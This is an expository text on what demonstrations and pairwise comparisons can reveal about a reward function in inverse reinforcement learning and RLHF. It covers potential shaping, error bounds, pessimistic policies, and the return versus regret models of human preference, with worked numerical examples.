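If two rewards predict the same choices, no amount of data can show which one a person has. Rawat and Rust count this identification problem among the main challenges that economists and IRL researchers share. How serious it is depends on the kind of data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much demonstrations, comparisons and several other sources can reveal about the reward. The analysis assumes unlimited data and a person who chooses exactly as the model predicts, so its results describe the most that any method could learn under that model.

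We can treat a data source as a function of the reward. For comparisons, $\text{data}(r)$ gives the probability, for every pair of trajectories, that a person with reward $r$ would choose one over the other. Rewards with the same $\text{data}(r)$ form a group. The data can identify the group that contains the person's reward, but not which reward in the group it is. The data determine the reward *up to* a family of changes if those changes can turn a reward into any other in its group, but never into one outside it.

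The ambiguity is harmless if it makes no difference to what the analyst wants to compute, such as an optimal policy. Writing the result of that computation as $\text{use}(r)$, the condition is

$$\text{data}(r_1) = \text{data}(r_2) \implies \text{use}(r_1) = \text{use}(r_2)$$

For example, doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so a planner doesn't need data that would rule out the doubled version.

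### Changes that choices may not reveal

Suppose an analyst adds 3 to the reward of every street that leads into the market square and subtracts 3 from every street that leads out. A driver who passes through the square gains 3 and loses it again, so the return of the trip stays the same. This is *potential shaping*. In general, the analyst assigns a potential $\Phi(s)$ to each state and changes the reward to

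$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Over a trajectory of $n$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$R'(\tau) = R(\tau) + \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of a terminal state is zero by definition, and in a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the term $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n)$ to zero. The return of a complete trajectory therefore changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the trip starts but not on anything the driver does.

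When actions have random results, reward can also move between the possible results of one action. The earlier gamble, which pays 10 with probability 0.1, is worth 1 on average. If winning were worth −8 and losing were worth 2, the average would still be 1, and a person who decides before the draw would gamble just as often. Skalse and colleagues use the term *S′-redistribution*, where $S'$ stands for the next state, for every change that preserves the average reward $\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, r(s, a, s')$ of each action in each state.

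Some transitions also never appear in the data. A transition is *impossible* if the environment never produces it, and *unreachable* if no trajectory from a start state includes it. The reward for either kind can usually take any value.

### Demonstrations

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the rationality coefficient $\beta$ is known, a Boltzmann-rational policy, here a softmax over optimal advantages, determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. The same is true of the maximum causal entropy policy, which is a softmax over soft Q-values.

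The proof for the maximum causal entropy policy is short. A softmax doesn't change if all the Q-values in a state rise by the same amount, and this is the only change that it can't detect. Two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ therefore produce the same policy exactly when their soft Q-values satisfy $Q_1(s,a) = Q_2(s,a) + B(s)$ for some function $B$. Substituting this into the recursion that defines soft Q-values gives

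$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_1(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_2(s,a,s') + B(s) - \gamma B(s')\big]$$

where the expectations are over the next state. The right-hand side is $r_2$ after potential shaping with $\Phi = -B$. Because the equation constrains only averages, it also allows redistribution, but nothing else.

An analyst who has recorded trajectories instead of the policy itself learns nothing about states the person can't reach, so the rewards for unreachable transitions can also take any value.

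A perfect demonstrator reveals less about the reward than a noisy one. If a driver always takes the best route, her trips fit any reward with the same optimal actions, so her log could be the same whether she dislikes hills slightly or intensely. This is why Ng and Russell needed a margin to choose among the candidate rewards.

### Comparisons

Comparisons can determine more. Suppose a person compares *trajectory fragments*, which can start anywhere and have any length, and is Boltzmann-rational in their returns. One of the fragments is empty and has a return of 0. Let $p$ be the probability that the person prefers a single step from $s$ to $s'$ to the empty fragment. Then

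$$r(s, a, s') = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a preference of 88% means a reward of 2. Every possible transition has its own comparison of this kind, so the data determine the reward completely, except on impossible transitions.

This result depends on very flexible comparisons. If all fragments had the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step would raise both returns equally, so the constant couldn't be determined from the data. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limiting fragment length to future work.

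If the person compares only complete trajectories, the log-odds of their choices determine every difference in return. Potential shaping changes each return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which cancels in a comparison if $\Phi$ has the same value in all start states. The comparisons therefore determine the reward up to shaping of this kind and changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions.

| Unlimited data, with $\beta$ known | What remains open |
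| --- | --- |
| Optimal policy | Any change that preserves the optimal actions |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy | Potential shaping, redistribution |
| Trajectories from either of those two policies | Potential shaping, redistribution, unreachable transitions |
| Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with a constant initial potential, unreachable transitions |
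| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions |

Recorded demonstrations cannot resolve any ambiguity about the reward that comparisons of complete trajectories leave, so an analyst with unlimited comparisons would learn nothing more by adding demonstrations from the same person. Any advantage of demonstrations, such as the quick early progress that Jeon and colleagues saw in their simulations, must come from faster learning.

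In a fixed environment, each source in the table is sufficient for computing an optimal policy. Noiseless comparisons, which aren't in the table, are an exception.

### Mistakes reveal size

A person who never makes mistakes always chooses a return of 10.1 over 10 and a return of 20 over 10, so their choices reveal only the order of the returns. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ makes the first choice 52% of the time and the second 99.995% of the time, so the frequencies also reveal the differences between them.

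Knowing how trajectories rank by reward is enough for planning when actions have deterministic results, because the planner only has to find the best trajectory. When results are random, the ranking may not be enough. Suppose the options are a safe payment of 5 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The gamble is the better choice because it is worth 6 on average. If the prize were worth 5.5 instead, the three outcomes would rank in the same order, but the gamble would be worth only 3.3, so the safe payment would be better.

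Even a person who makes no mistakes can reveal how much they value different outcomes by choosing between gambles. If they are indifferent between a guaranteed reward of 5 and an even chance of winning a prize or nothing, the prize must be worth 10. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility. Skalse and colleagues prove that such choices determine the reward up to a positive scale factor, potential shaping that gives every initial state the same potential, and the rewards of unreachable transitions.

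An analyst can infer the sizes of score differences from mistakes only with the right noise model. Suppose A beats B in 73% of comparisons and A beats C in 99%. Under logistic noise, the score differences are 1.0 and 4.6, a ratio of 4.6. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, they are 0.61 and 2.33, a ratio of 3.8. The choice of noise model changes even the relative sizes of the differences, though not the ranking of A, B and C. The two models also predict different rates of B beating C (97.3% under logistic noise and 95.7% under Gaussian), so an analyst with a very large dataset could distinguish them.

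The data determine the scale of the reward only if the analyst knows $\beta$, because choices in both demonstrations and comparisons depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward. When $\beta$ is unknown, the analyst has to fix the scale by convention. For example, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. The scale doesn't affect which policy is optimal, but it matters when a developer weighs the reward against a penalty.

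### Rewards for text

For a language model, let $R(x, y)$ be the total reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. If a demonstrator picks responses by a softmax over total reward, then for any two responses

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y' \mid x) = \beta\big(R(x, y) - R(x, y')\big)$$

The log-odds of $y$ over $y'$ are the same in a Bradley-Terry comparison as in Boltzmann-rational demonstrations. Demonstrations and same-prompt comparisons therefore both determine $R(x, y)$ up to a term $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. In environments with random transitions, comparisons have the advantage of ruling out redistribution of reward among an action's possible next states. This advantage doesn't apply to text generation, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result.

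The theorem about complete trajectories leaves one constant undetermined, shared by all start states, because it includes comparisons between trajectories with different starts. Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, which leaves a separate constant $c(x)$ undetermined for each prompt $x$. If a reward model gives a poem a score of 4 and a proof for a different prompt a score of 1, the data provide no reason to think that the poem is the better answer to its prompt. The model's scores include some value of $c(x)$, which comes from the network's initialization and the way it generalizes. This value doesn't affect the choice among answers to one prompt, but it matters if a developer uses the scores to decide which prompts have poor answers.

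Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend easily to comparisons between responses to different prompts. Such comparisons would link the constants for those prompts, but annotators would have to judge, for example, whether a good poem is better than a good proof.

The data also can't determine how a response's total reward divides among its tokens. Suppose a prompt asks for the color of the sky at noon and every response has two tokens. The table shows two reward functions with the same totals.

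| Response | Total | Reward on the last token only | Reward on both tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light blue | 3 | 0, then 3 | 2, then 1 |
| Light green | 0 | 0, then 0 | 2, then −2 |
| Dark blue | 1 | 0, then 1 | 1, then 0 |
| Dark green | 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then −1 |

Potential shaping turns the first function into the second, using a potential of 2 after "Light", 1 after "Dark", and 0 at the prompt and at the end of the response. With $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, the soft Q-values of "Light" and "Dark" are 3.05 and 1.31 under both functions, so a softmax demonstrator starts with "Light" 85% of the time.

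The same construction works for any two token-level rewards $r$ and $r'$ that give every response the same total. For each partial response, let $\Phi$ be the sum of $r' - r$ over the tokens so far. $\Phi$ is well defined because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial response. It is zero at the prompt, where there are no response tokens yet, and at the end, where the totals agree. Each token satisfies $r' = r + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which is potential shaping without a discount. Spreading a response's score over its tokens may make training easier, but the comparisons contain no evidence favoring any particular way of doing so.

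Comparisons of unfinished responses could provide such evidence. An annotator who chose between "Light" and "Dark" based only on the reward so far would pick "Light" 50% of the time under the first function and 73% under the second. But people may well judge an unfinished response by how they expect it to end.

### Coverage

Unlimited data are useful only if they include the relevant options. For demonstrations, the demonstrator must give every response some probability, which the softmax guarantees, and each response must appear often enough for the analyst to estimate its frequency. Bad responses hardly ever appear. With $\beta = 1$, a response whose reward is 20 lower than the best response's appears about once for every 485 million appearances of the best.

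Comparisons form a graph in which each response is a point and a line joins every pair that annotators have compared. If the graph is connected, the analyst can find the reward difference between any two responses by adding the differences along a path between them. If annotators compare only A with B and C with D, the data can't determine whether A is better than C. With $K$ responses, $K - 1$ well-chosen pairs are enough to connect the graph. A chain of ten compared pairs with a reward gap of 2 at each step can measure a response that scores 20 below the best, since the worse option still wins 12% of the time at each step.

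Zhu and colleagues express this condition through the graph's *Laplacian*, a matrix built from the compared pairs. When the graph is connected, the matrix maps a change in the scores to zero only if the change adds the same number to every score.

Real datasets fall far short of this standard. Annotators have compared only a few of the astronomical number of possible responses to a typical prompt, so the reward model has to generalize to the rest. If politeness adds the same amount to the score on every prompt, comparisons on one prompt are informative about another, and the data only need to cover all the directions in which features can differ. That assumption restricts the reward before any data are collected. Without such a restriction, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, as Skalse and colleagues point out for environments with very different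 reachable states.

### When the odds change

Analysts often want to use a reward in a different environment from the one where they learned it. For example, a robot might learn a reward in a simulator whose physics differ slightly from the real world. Skalse and colleagues prove that even small differences like these can make a reward learned from demonstrations useless.

The gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 has a true value of 1, which rises to 2 if the chance of winning rises to 0.2. An analyst who watched the person under the old odds knows only that the average was 1. Values of −458 for winning and 52 for losing fit that data, since $0.1 \times (-458) + 0.9 \times 52 = 1$, but they make the new average $0.2 \times (-458) + 0.8 \times 52 = -50$. Other pairs of values fit equally well, and the new average can be any number, depending on the pair.

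The theorem covers every action whose transition probabilities change. Let $T_1$ be the old probabilities, $T_2$ the new ones, and $g(s,a)$ any function. Then some redistribution of the true reward under $T_1$ has the average $g(s,a)$ under $T_2$ wherever $T_1$ and $T_2$ differ. For each such action, the rewards for the possible next states have to satisfy two linear equations, one for each set of probabilities. Two different probability distributions are linearly independent, so the equations always have a solution. The result applies to any data source computable from Q-values, including all the demonstration models above.

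The theorem requires a reward that depends on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, redistribution is impossible, and Q-values determine the reward exactly. With demonstrations, however, the reward may still be ambiguous under this restriction. Suppose winning and losing lead to separate states, each with its own reward and no further choices. The reward now depends only on the current state, but the decision to gamble still reveals only an average of the two rewards, so −458 and 52 remain possible.

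Comparisons of complete trajectories avoid this failure. Comparing a win with a loss gives the difference of 10, and potential shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. The learned reward therefore stays usable under the new odds, as long as they don't make new transitions reachable.

Demonstrations in more than one environment also help. If the analyst watches the person choose under both sets of odds and knows the value of the safe alternative, the averages of 1 and 2 give two equations whose only solution is 10 for winning and 0 for losing. Skalse and colleagues see more promise in combining environments than in combining types of feedback, because most types leave similar ambiguities in a single environment.

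### How fast the estimates improve

With finite data, the question becomes how far the fitted reward is likely to be from the true one. Zhu and colleagues answer it for rewards that are linear in $d$ known features. Let $\theta$ be the true weights, $\hat\theta$ the maximum-likelihood weights, and $f(a_i) - f(b_i)$ the feature difference in comparison $i$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, after $n$ comparisons,

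$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \Big[(\hat\theta - \theta) \cdot \big(f(a_i) - f(b_i)\big)\Big]^2} \;\leq\; \frac{C}{\kappa} \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the score differences of the pairs that annotators compared. To halve the bound, a developer needs four times as many comparisons.

The factor $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible score differences. If no difference exceeds $M$, then $\kappa = 1/(2 + e^M + e^{-M})$. Raising $M$ from 2 to 10 makes the bound about 2,300 times larger, because when two scores differ by 10, the worse option wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and most datasets would contain no such wins from which to estimate the size of the gap. For trajectories with many steps, the possible difference in return grows with the number of steps, and the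 bound grows exponentially with that difference.

The bounds for rankings and MaxEnt IRL have the same form.

| Data | Extra factor in the bound | Pairs over which the error is averaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | None | Compared pairs |
| Rankings of $K$ options, split into pairs | None | All pairs within each ranking |
| Rankings of $K$ options, full likelihood | $K^2$ | All pairs within each ranking |
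| Demonstrations (MaxEnt IRL) | $N$ | All pairs of trajectories from the same start |

$N$ is the largest number of trajectories that begin in any one start state. On a street grid with 138 billion routes, offsetting the factor of $N$ in the bound would take about $2 \times 10^{22}$ times as many demonstrations. If the bound reflected how many demonstrations are needed in practice, MaxEnt IRL would be impractical for all but tiny problems.

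The factor probably comes from a loose analysis. For rankings, the bound for the full likelihood is $K^2$ times larger than the bound for the version split into pairwise comparisons, even though the full likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples. Zhu and colleagues think the dependence on $K$ is probably loose, and suggest that splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons might improve the dependence on $N$. A simple example also suggests that the bound is loose. Suppose each of a driver's four routes is replaced by a thousand identical copies. She takes each type of route as often as before, so every recorded trip is exactly as informative about her weights, but the bound is a thousand times larger.

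Zhu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for neural rewards. Their bound includes a term that depends on how sharply the network's output curves as its parameters change, and this term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. The true reward still minimizes the expected loss, but they leave open how to get a bound that goes to zero.

### A good fit with a bad policy

The error bound covers the pairs that annotators compared, but a policy that maximizes the fitted reward can choose any option. Zhu and colleagues show the consequences in an example with four options. The true weights are −1 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second. Annotators compare options 1 and 2 $n-1$ times, and options 2 and 3 once.

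| Option | Features | True score | Fitted score if option 2 beats option 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Options 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so a large $n$ determines the second weight very accurately. The first weight depends entirely on the single comparison of options 2 and 3. If option 2 wins, which happens with probability $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, the fit makes the first weight as large as the limit on the weights allows, about 1.36. In that case, a policy that picks the highest fitted score chooses option 1, although option 4 is better by 1.

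More comparisons of options 1 and 2 don't help, so the expected loss approaches 0.27 as $n$ grows. (The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 for every $n$ above 1, although the proof only covers $n$ above 500.) The root-mean-square error, however, goes to zero. The first weight is wrong by 2.36, but it affects only one comparison, so with $n = 1{,}000$ it adds only 0.075 to the root-mean-square error.

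Demonstrations from the same person would correct this mistake. A softmax demonstrator would pick option 1 or 2 in 27% of demonstrations, so a few dozen would show that the first weight is negative.

Pessimism corrects it without new data. The analyst takes all the weights that are consistent with the comparisons, within the error bound, and gives each option the lowest score that any of them allows. For an option with features $f$, this is

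$$\hat\theta \cdot (f - v) - b_n \big\lVert (\Sigma + \eta I)^{-1/2} (f - v) \big\rVert$$

where $b_n$ is the error bound, $\Sigma$ is the average of $(f(a_i) - f(b_i))(f(a_i) - f(b_i))^\top$ over the comparisons, and $\eta$ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible. The penalty is large when the comparisons contain little information about the direction $f - v$.

The reference $v$ is needed because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Without it, uncertainty about an amount shared by all options could make the penalty very large, even though that amount doesn't affect which option is best. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

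In the example, with option 3 as the reference, the norm in the penalty is about $\sqrt{n}$ for options 1 and 2 and about 1 for option 4. Since $b_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, the penalty for option 4 goes to zero as the data grow, while the penalties for options 1 and 2 don't. As long as the true weights are among those the analyst considers, option 1's pessimistic score can't exceed its true score of −0.9, so the policy won't choose it over option 3. With enough data, the policy chooses option 4.

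Zhu and colleagues also simulated this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each sample size 100 times. As the number of comparisons grew, the weights converged in the sense of the error bound and the pessimistic policy's loss approached zero, but the policy that maximized the fitted score didn't improve.

In general, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times $b_n$ times the norm in the penalty, evaluated at the average features of the best policy's choices. The data therefore have to cover the best policy's choices but needn't cover bad options well. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They also extend the guarantee to MaxEnt IRL, with the same factor of $N$ as before.

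If a developer can still collect data, another remedy is to request the comparisons whose feature differences the existing data cover least. In the example, that would mean asking more annotators to compare options 2 and 3.

The pessimistic score is hard to compute for a neural network because the set of plausible weights no longer has a simple shape. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model as a substitute, since it discourages the policy from moving to responses the data don't cover.

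## What the chooser is taken to evaluate

The identification results depend on an assumption about what people judge. Skalse and colleagues assumed that annotators compare the returns of trajectories and that demonstrators respond to Q-values or advantages. Any of these quantities can go in the softmax, so two analysts can use the same Bradley-Terry formula but disagree about which quantity belongs in it.

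In chess, for example, the reward is 0 until the last move, so any two clips from the middle of a game have a return of 0. Someone who compares White's returns would be indifferent between a clip in which White captures a queen and one in which White loses a queen. Most chess players would prefer the first, because it leaves White in a better position.

### Returns, Q-values and regret

Christiano and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips, or *segments*, and assumed that people compare the rewards collected during each one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found the same assumption in nearly all later work on learning from comparisons, including InstructGPT (*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, 2022). For a segment $\tau$ of $n$ steps, the quantity in the exponent is the return $R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$.

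Most IRL instead assumes that the chooser compares actions by their Q-values. A driver who picks a turn by its Q-value has to predict the rewards over the rest of the trip, whereas an annotator who compares returns only has to add up the rewards in the behavior shown on the screen.

Knox and colleagues propose that annotators look ahead too. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the Q-value of action $a$ under that policy. The *optimal advantage* $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. The *regret* of a segment is the total that its actions gave up:

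$$\text{regret}(\tau) = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

The annotator then prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(\text{regret}(\tau_2) - \text{regret}(\tau_1))\big)$.

Without discounting, the definitions give a simple relation between return and regret:

$$R(\tau) = V^*(s_0) - V^*(s_n) - \text{regret}(\tau) + \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

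The sum at the end measures luck, since each term is the difference between a step's outcome and its average outcome. Return and regret can therefore rank two segments differently if the segments start in different positions, end in different positions, or differ in luck.

Suppose a driver is six streets from her destination on a straight road, and each street takes one minute to drive, for a reward of −1. In one segment she drives two streets towards the destination and ends four streets away. In the other she drives two streets in the opposite direction and ends eight streets away. With $\beta = 1$, the models predict different choices.

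| Quantity in the exponent | Towards | Away | Probability of choosing "towards" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return of the segment | −2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Optimal Q-value of the first move | −6 | −8 | 0.881 |
| Summed optimal advantage (negated regret) | 0 | −4 | 0.982 |

The Q-value row describes a demonstrator choosing her first move, and the other two rows describe an annotator comparing whole segments. This example involves no luck, unlike the earlier comparison of a lucky gamble with a safe payment. In that comparison, judging by regret instead of return lowers the probability of preferring the gamble from 99.3% to 1.8%.

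### What the regret model requires

The regret model requires more of the annotator, who has to recognize good decisions. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder in an unfamiliar domain.

It also requires computing $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the current reward at every step of the fit. The partition function still has only two terms, but computing each one requires a planner. Knox and colleagues approximate these values by choosing a set of policies in advance and calculating the features that each policy would collect on average from every state. If the reward is linear in those features, the value of each policy under new weights is a dot product, and the highest value in the set approximates $V^*$ from below.

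Unlimited comparisons by regret determine which policies are optimal, even if annotators never make mistakes, but comparisons by return sometimes don't, with or without mistakes. For example, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how equal-length segments compare by return. These comparisons therefore can't distinguish a reward of −1 per street from a reward of +1, even though +1 makes it optimal never to arrive. Comparisons by regret can distinguish the two because the change alters which moves are best.

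However, comparisons based on regret lack some information that comparisons based on returns contain. An annotator who judges only decisions is indifferent between winning and losing the same gamble, so their choices show whether the gamble was worth taking but not what each outcome was worth. Optimal advantages follow from Q-values, so the reward inferred from these comparisons may be useless once the odds change, a weakness that Skalse and colleagues proved for demonstrations.

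### How people judged a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who learned to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move subtracted 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. Reaching the destination added 50, and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. Participants saw these rewards as dollar amounts and practiced the task, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

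Since they had set the rewards, they could calculate the return and regret of every segment. For each model they fitted only a scaling factor, equivalent to $\beta$, and measured the loss on held-out answers. Predicting 50% for every pair gives a loss of 0.69. The loss was 0.62 for the return model and 0.57 for the regret model.

Neither model predicts individual answers well, since a model that gave every recorded choice a probability of 57% would also have a loss of about 0.57. But a second test supports the idea that people look beyond the segment's own rewards. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people tended to favor the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

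The researchers also fitted rewards to the answers and computed the best policy for each. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, but the regret model almost always did slightly better. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model reached near-optimal driving more often.

Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the return model's results, because without it the model's policies did worse than random driving. The evidence is still narrow. Participants had learned a stated reward on a single map rather than judging behavior by their own values. The van's moves were also deterministic, so the data can't show whether people would discount luck in their judgments.

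### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, it is surprising that models fitted to returns work so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The usual method fits a score to each action so that the total scores of segments predict people's choices. If people respond to summed advantages, these scores approximate $A^*$, and developers then use them as a reward.

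With the exact $A^*$, this mistake is harmless. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so a policy that always takes a best action achieves the highest possible return, 0, from any state and under any discount factor. The substitution amounts to potential shaping with $V^*$ as the potential, and it can speed up policy training because the immediate score shows which action is best. In the paper's gridworlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on the learned advantages than on the true reward.

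The undetermined constant in fitted scores can stop a planner from taking the driver to her destination. Her true advantages are 0 for a move towards the destination and −2 for a move away, but scores of 1.5 and −0.5 fit comparisons of equal-length segments just as well. With those scores, driving one street forward and one street back gains 1 and can be repeated forever, so a planner that maximizes total score never takes her to the destination. With scores of 0.5 and −1.5, the round trip loses 1 and the planner takes her there. A greedy policy, which takes the highest-scoring move at each junction, reaches the destination in both cases.

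Knox and colleagues compared planning against greedy choice in 1,080 runs on 90 small gridworlds, using simulated preferences based on regret. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total and whether the true optimal policy ends the task.

Their remedy is to include segments that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for every step after it. These steps give the fit a fixed reference point. In 30 gridworlds, this moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Knox and colleagues advise against subtracting the highest score in each state, because that could change the optimal policy if people had compared returns after all.

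Planning also works better than greedy choice when the map changes. Suppose the driver's usual street closes. At the junction before it, the highest-scoring move still available may be to turn back, but at the previous junction the highest-scoring move still leads towards the closed street, so a greedy driver goes back and forth. If actions are deterministic and the scores are exact, the total score of a complete trip is still its return minus a constant, so a planner with the new map finds the best detour.

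### Asking people a different question

Researchers can also try to influence people to choose in the way a preference model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this in the delivery game. They displayed the return or regret of each segment, taught participants to calculate one of these quantities, or changed only the wording of the question. Displaying the values is just a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the true reward.

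For the last method, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Intervention | Intended quantity | Participants (treated, control) | Closer fit than the control group? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displaying the numbers | Return | 39, 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
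| Displaying the numbers | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training | Return | 10, 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training, then a different game | Return | 10, 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10, 10 | No |
| Changing the question | Return | 9, 9 | Yes, p < 0.05 |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9, 9 | Slightly, not significant |

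Training people to use regret did not carry over to the different game, possibly because the training was tiring. The regret group reported more difficulty focusing than the return group did. There was also less room for improvement, since the control group's answers already fit the regret model better than the return group's answers fit the return model.

In a follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so that good decisions could have bad results. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would judge each path by its rewards and final position, including the effects of luck. Instead, the question moved answers significantly towards regret. The "better decision-making" question had no significant effect in this version.

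A closer fit usually led to a better learned reward. The exception was training people to use return in the original game. This made the learned reward worse, which the researchers attribute to the return model's identification problems. Most groups had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests compared individual answers rather than people, so the p-values are probably too small.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of judgment. With a lottery, for example, judgments based on return show that winning is better than losing, and those based on regret show that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

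### Demonstrations as comparisons between actions

A theoretical paper by Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, also connects Q-values to the Bradley-Terry model. It interprets a demonstration as a series of choices, one in each state the expert visits, under a Bradley-Terry model extended to more than two options. Each action's score is $\beta Q(s,a)$, where $Q$ is the soft Q-value. For the driver with four routes, the first turn is a pairwise comparison between left (2.31) and right (0.69), and these scores include the rest of the trip.

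An ordinary choice model can give the options in one context any scores, regardless of the scores in another. In IRL, the scores must satisfy *Bellman consistency*, which means that they all come from one reward through the soft Q-value recursion. Yet this rules out nothing until the analyst restricts the reward. Belomestny and colleagues show that any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability is the maximum causal entropy policy for every reward of the form

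$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a \mid s) + f(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[f(s')]$$

where $f$ can be any function of the state. Every pattern of choices therefore fits some reward, and the recursion serves to translate scores into rewards. The freedom in $f$ is potential shaping again. Belomestny and colleagues settle it by convention, taking the reward with the smallest mean square over the states and actions in the expert's behavior.

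Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, start from comparisons instead. An annotator sees two actions in a state and prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(Q(s,a) - Q(s,b))\big)$, again with soft Q-values. The researchers fit a policy directly, without a reward model, by predicting this choice with probability

$$\sigma\big(\alpha(\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s))\big)$$

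where $\alpha$ is a setting of the algorithm. With unlimited data the two probabilities match for every pair, so $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ equals $(\beta/\alpha)\, Q(s,a)$ plus a constant for each state. The result is a softmax over soft Q-values. It is also the maximum causal entropy policy, provided that the weight on entropy in the definition of $Q$ is $\alpha/\beta$. The fit needs no planner because the annotators have already looked ahead.

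Khorasani and colleagues tested their method in a gridworld where 40% of moves went in the opposite direction. It learned faster than a method that first fits a reward model. But the simulated annotators compared the returns of whole trajectories, so the result is not evidence that people compare Q-values.

A similar connection holds for segments. Let $A(s,a)$ now be the soft advantage, the soft Q-value minus the soft value of the state. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability $e^{\beta A(s,a)}$. Multiplying these probabilities along a segment gives $e^{\beta \sum_t A(s_t, a_t)}$, so an annotator who compares summed soft advantages prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

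$$\frac{\pi(\tau_1)}{\pi(\tau_1) + \pi(\tau_2)}, \qquad \pi(\tau) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This annotator tends to prefer the segment whose actions the demonstrator would be more likely to take. The only unknown in the formula is the policy, so an analyst can fit the policy without computing values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2023 method, contrastive preference learning, that uses the regret model to learn a policy directly from comparisons.

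### Complete answers to one prompt

When a language model writes a single answer to a prompt, return and regret predict the same preferences. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, prove this in a lemma, and the relation between return and regret shows why. Adding a token has only one possible result, so there is no luck. Nothing follows the end of the text, so $V^*(s_n) = 0$. This leaves

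$$R(x, y) = V^*(x) - \text{regret}(x, y)$$

and $V^*(x)$ cancels because both answers have the same prompt. The proof works for the advantages of any policy, not only the best one.

In the earlier example about the color of the sky, "Light blue" has a total reward of 3 and "Dark blue" has a total of 1. The best answer has a total reward of 3, so their regrets are 0 and 2. The rewards and the regrets both differ by 2, so both models predict that annotators prefer "Light blue" 88% of the time. If we treat the whole answer as one action, its Q-value is its total reward, so using Q-values gives the same prediction.

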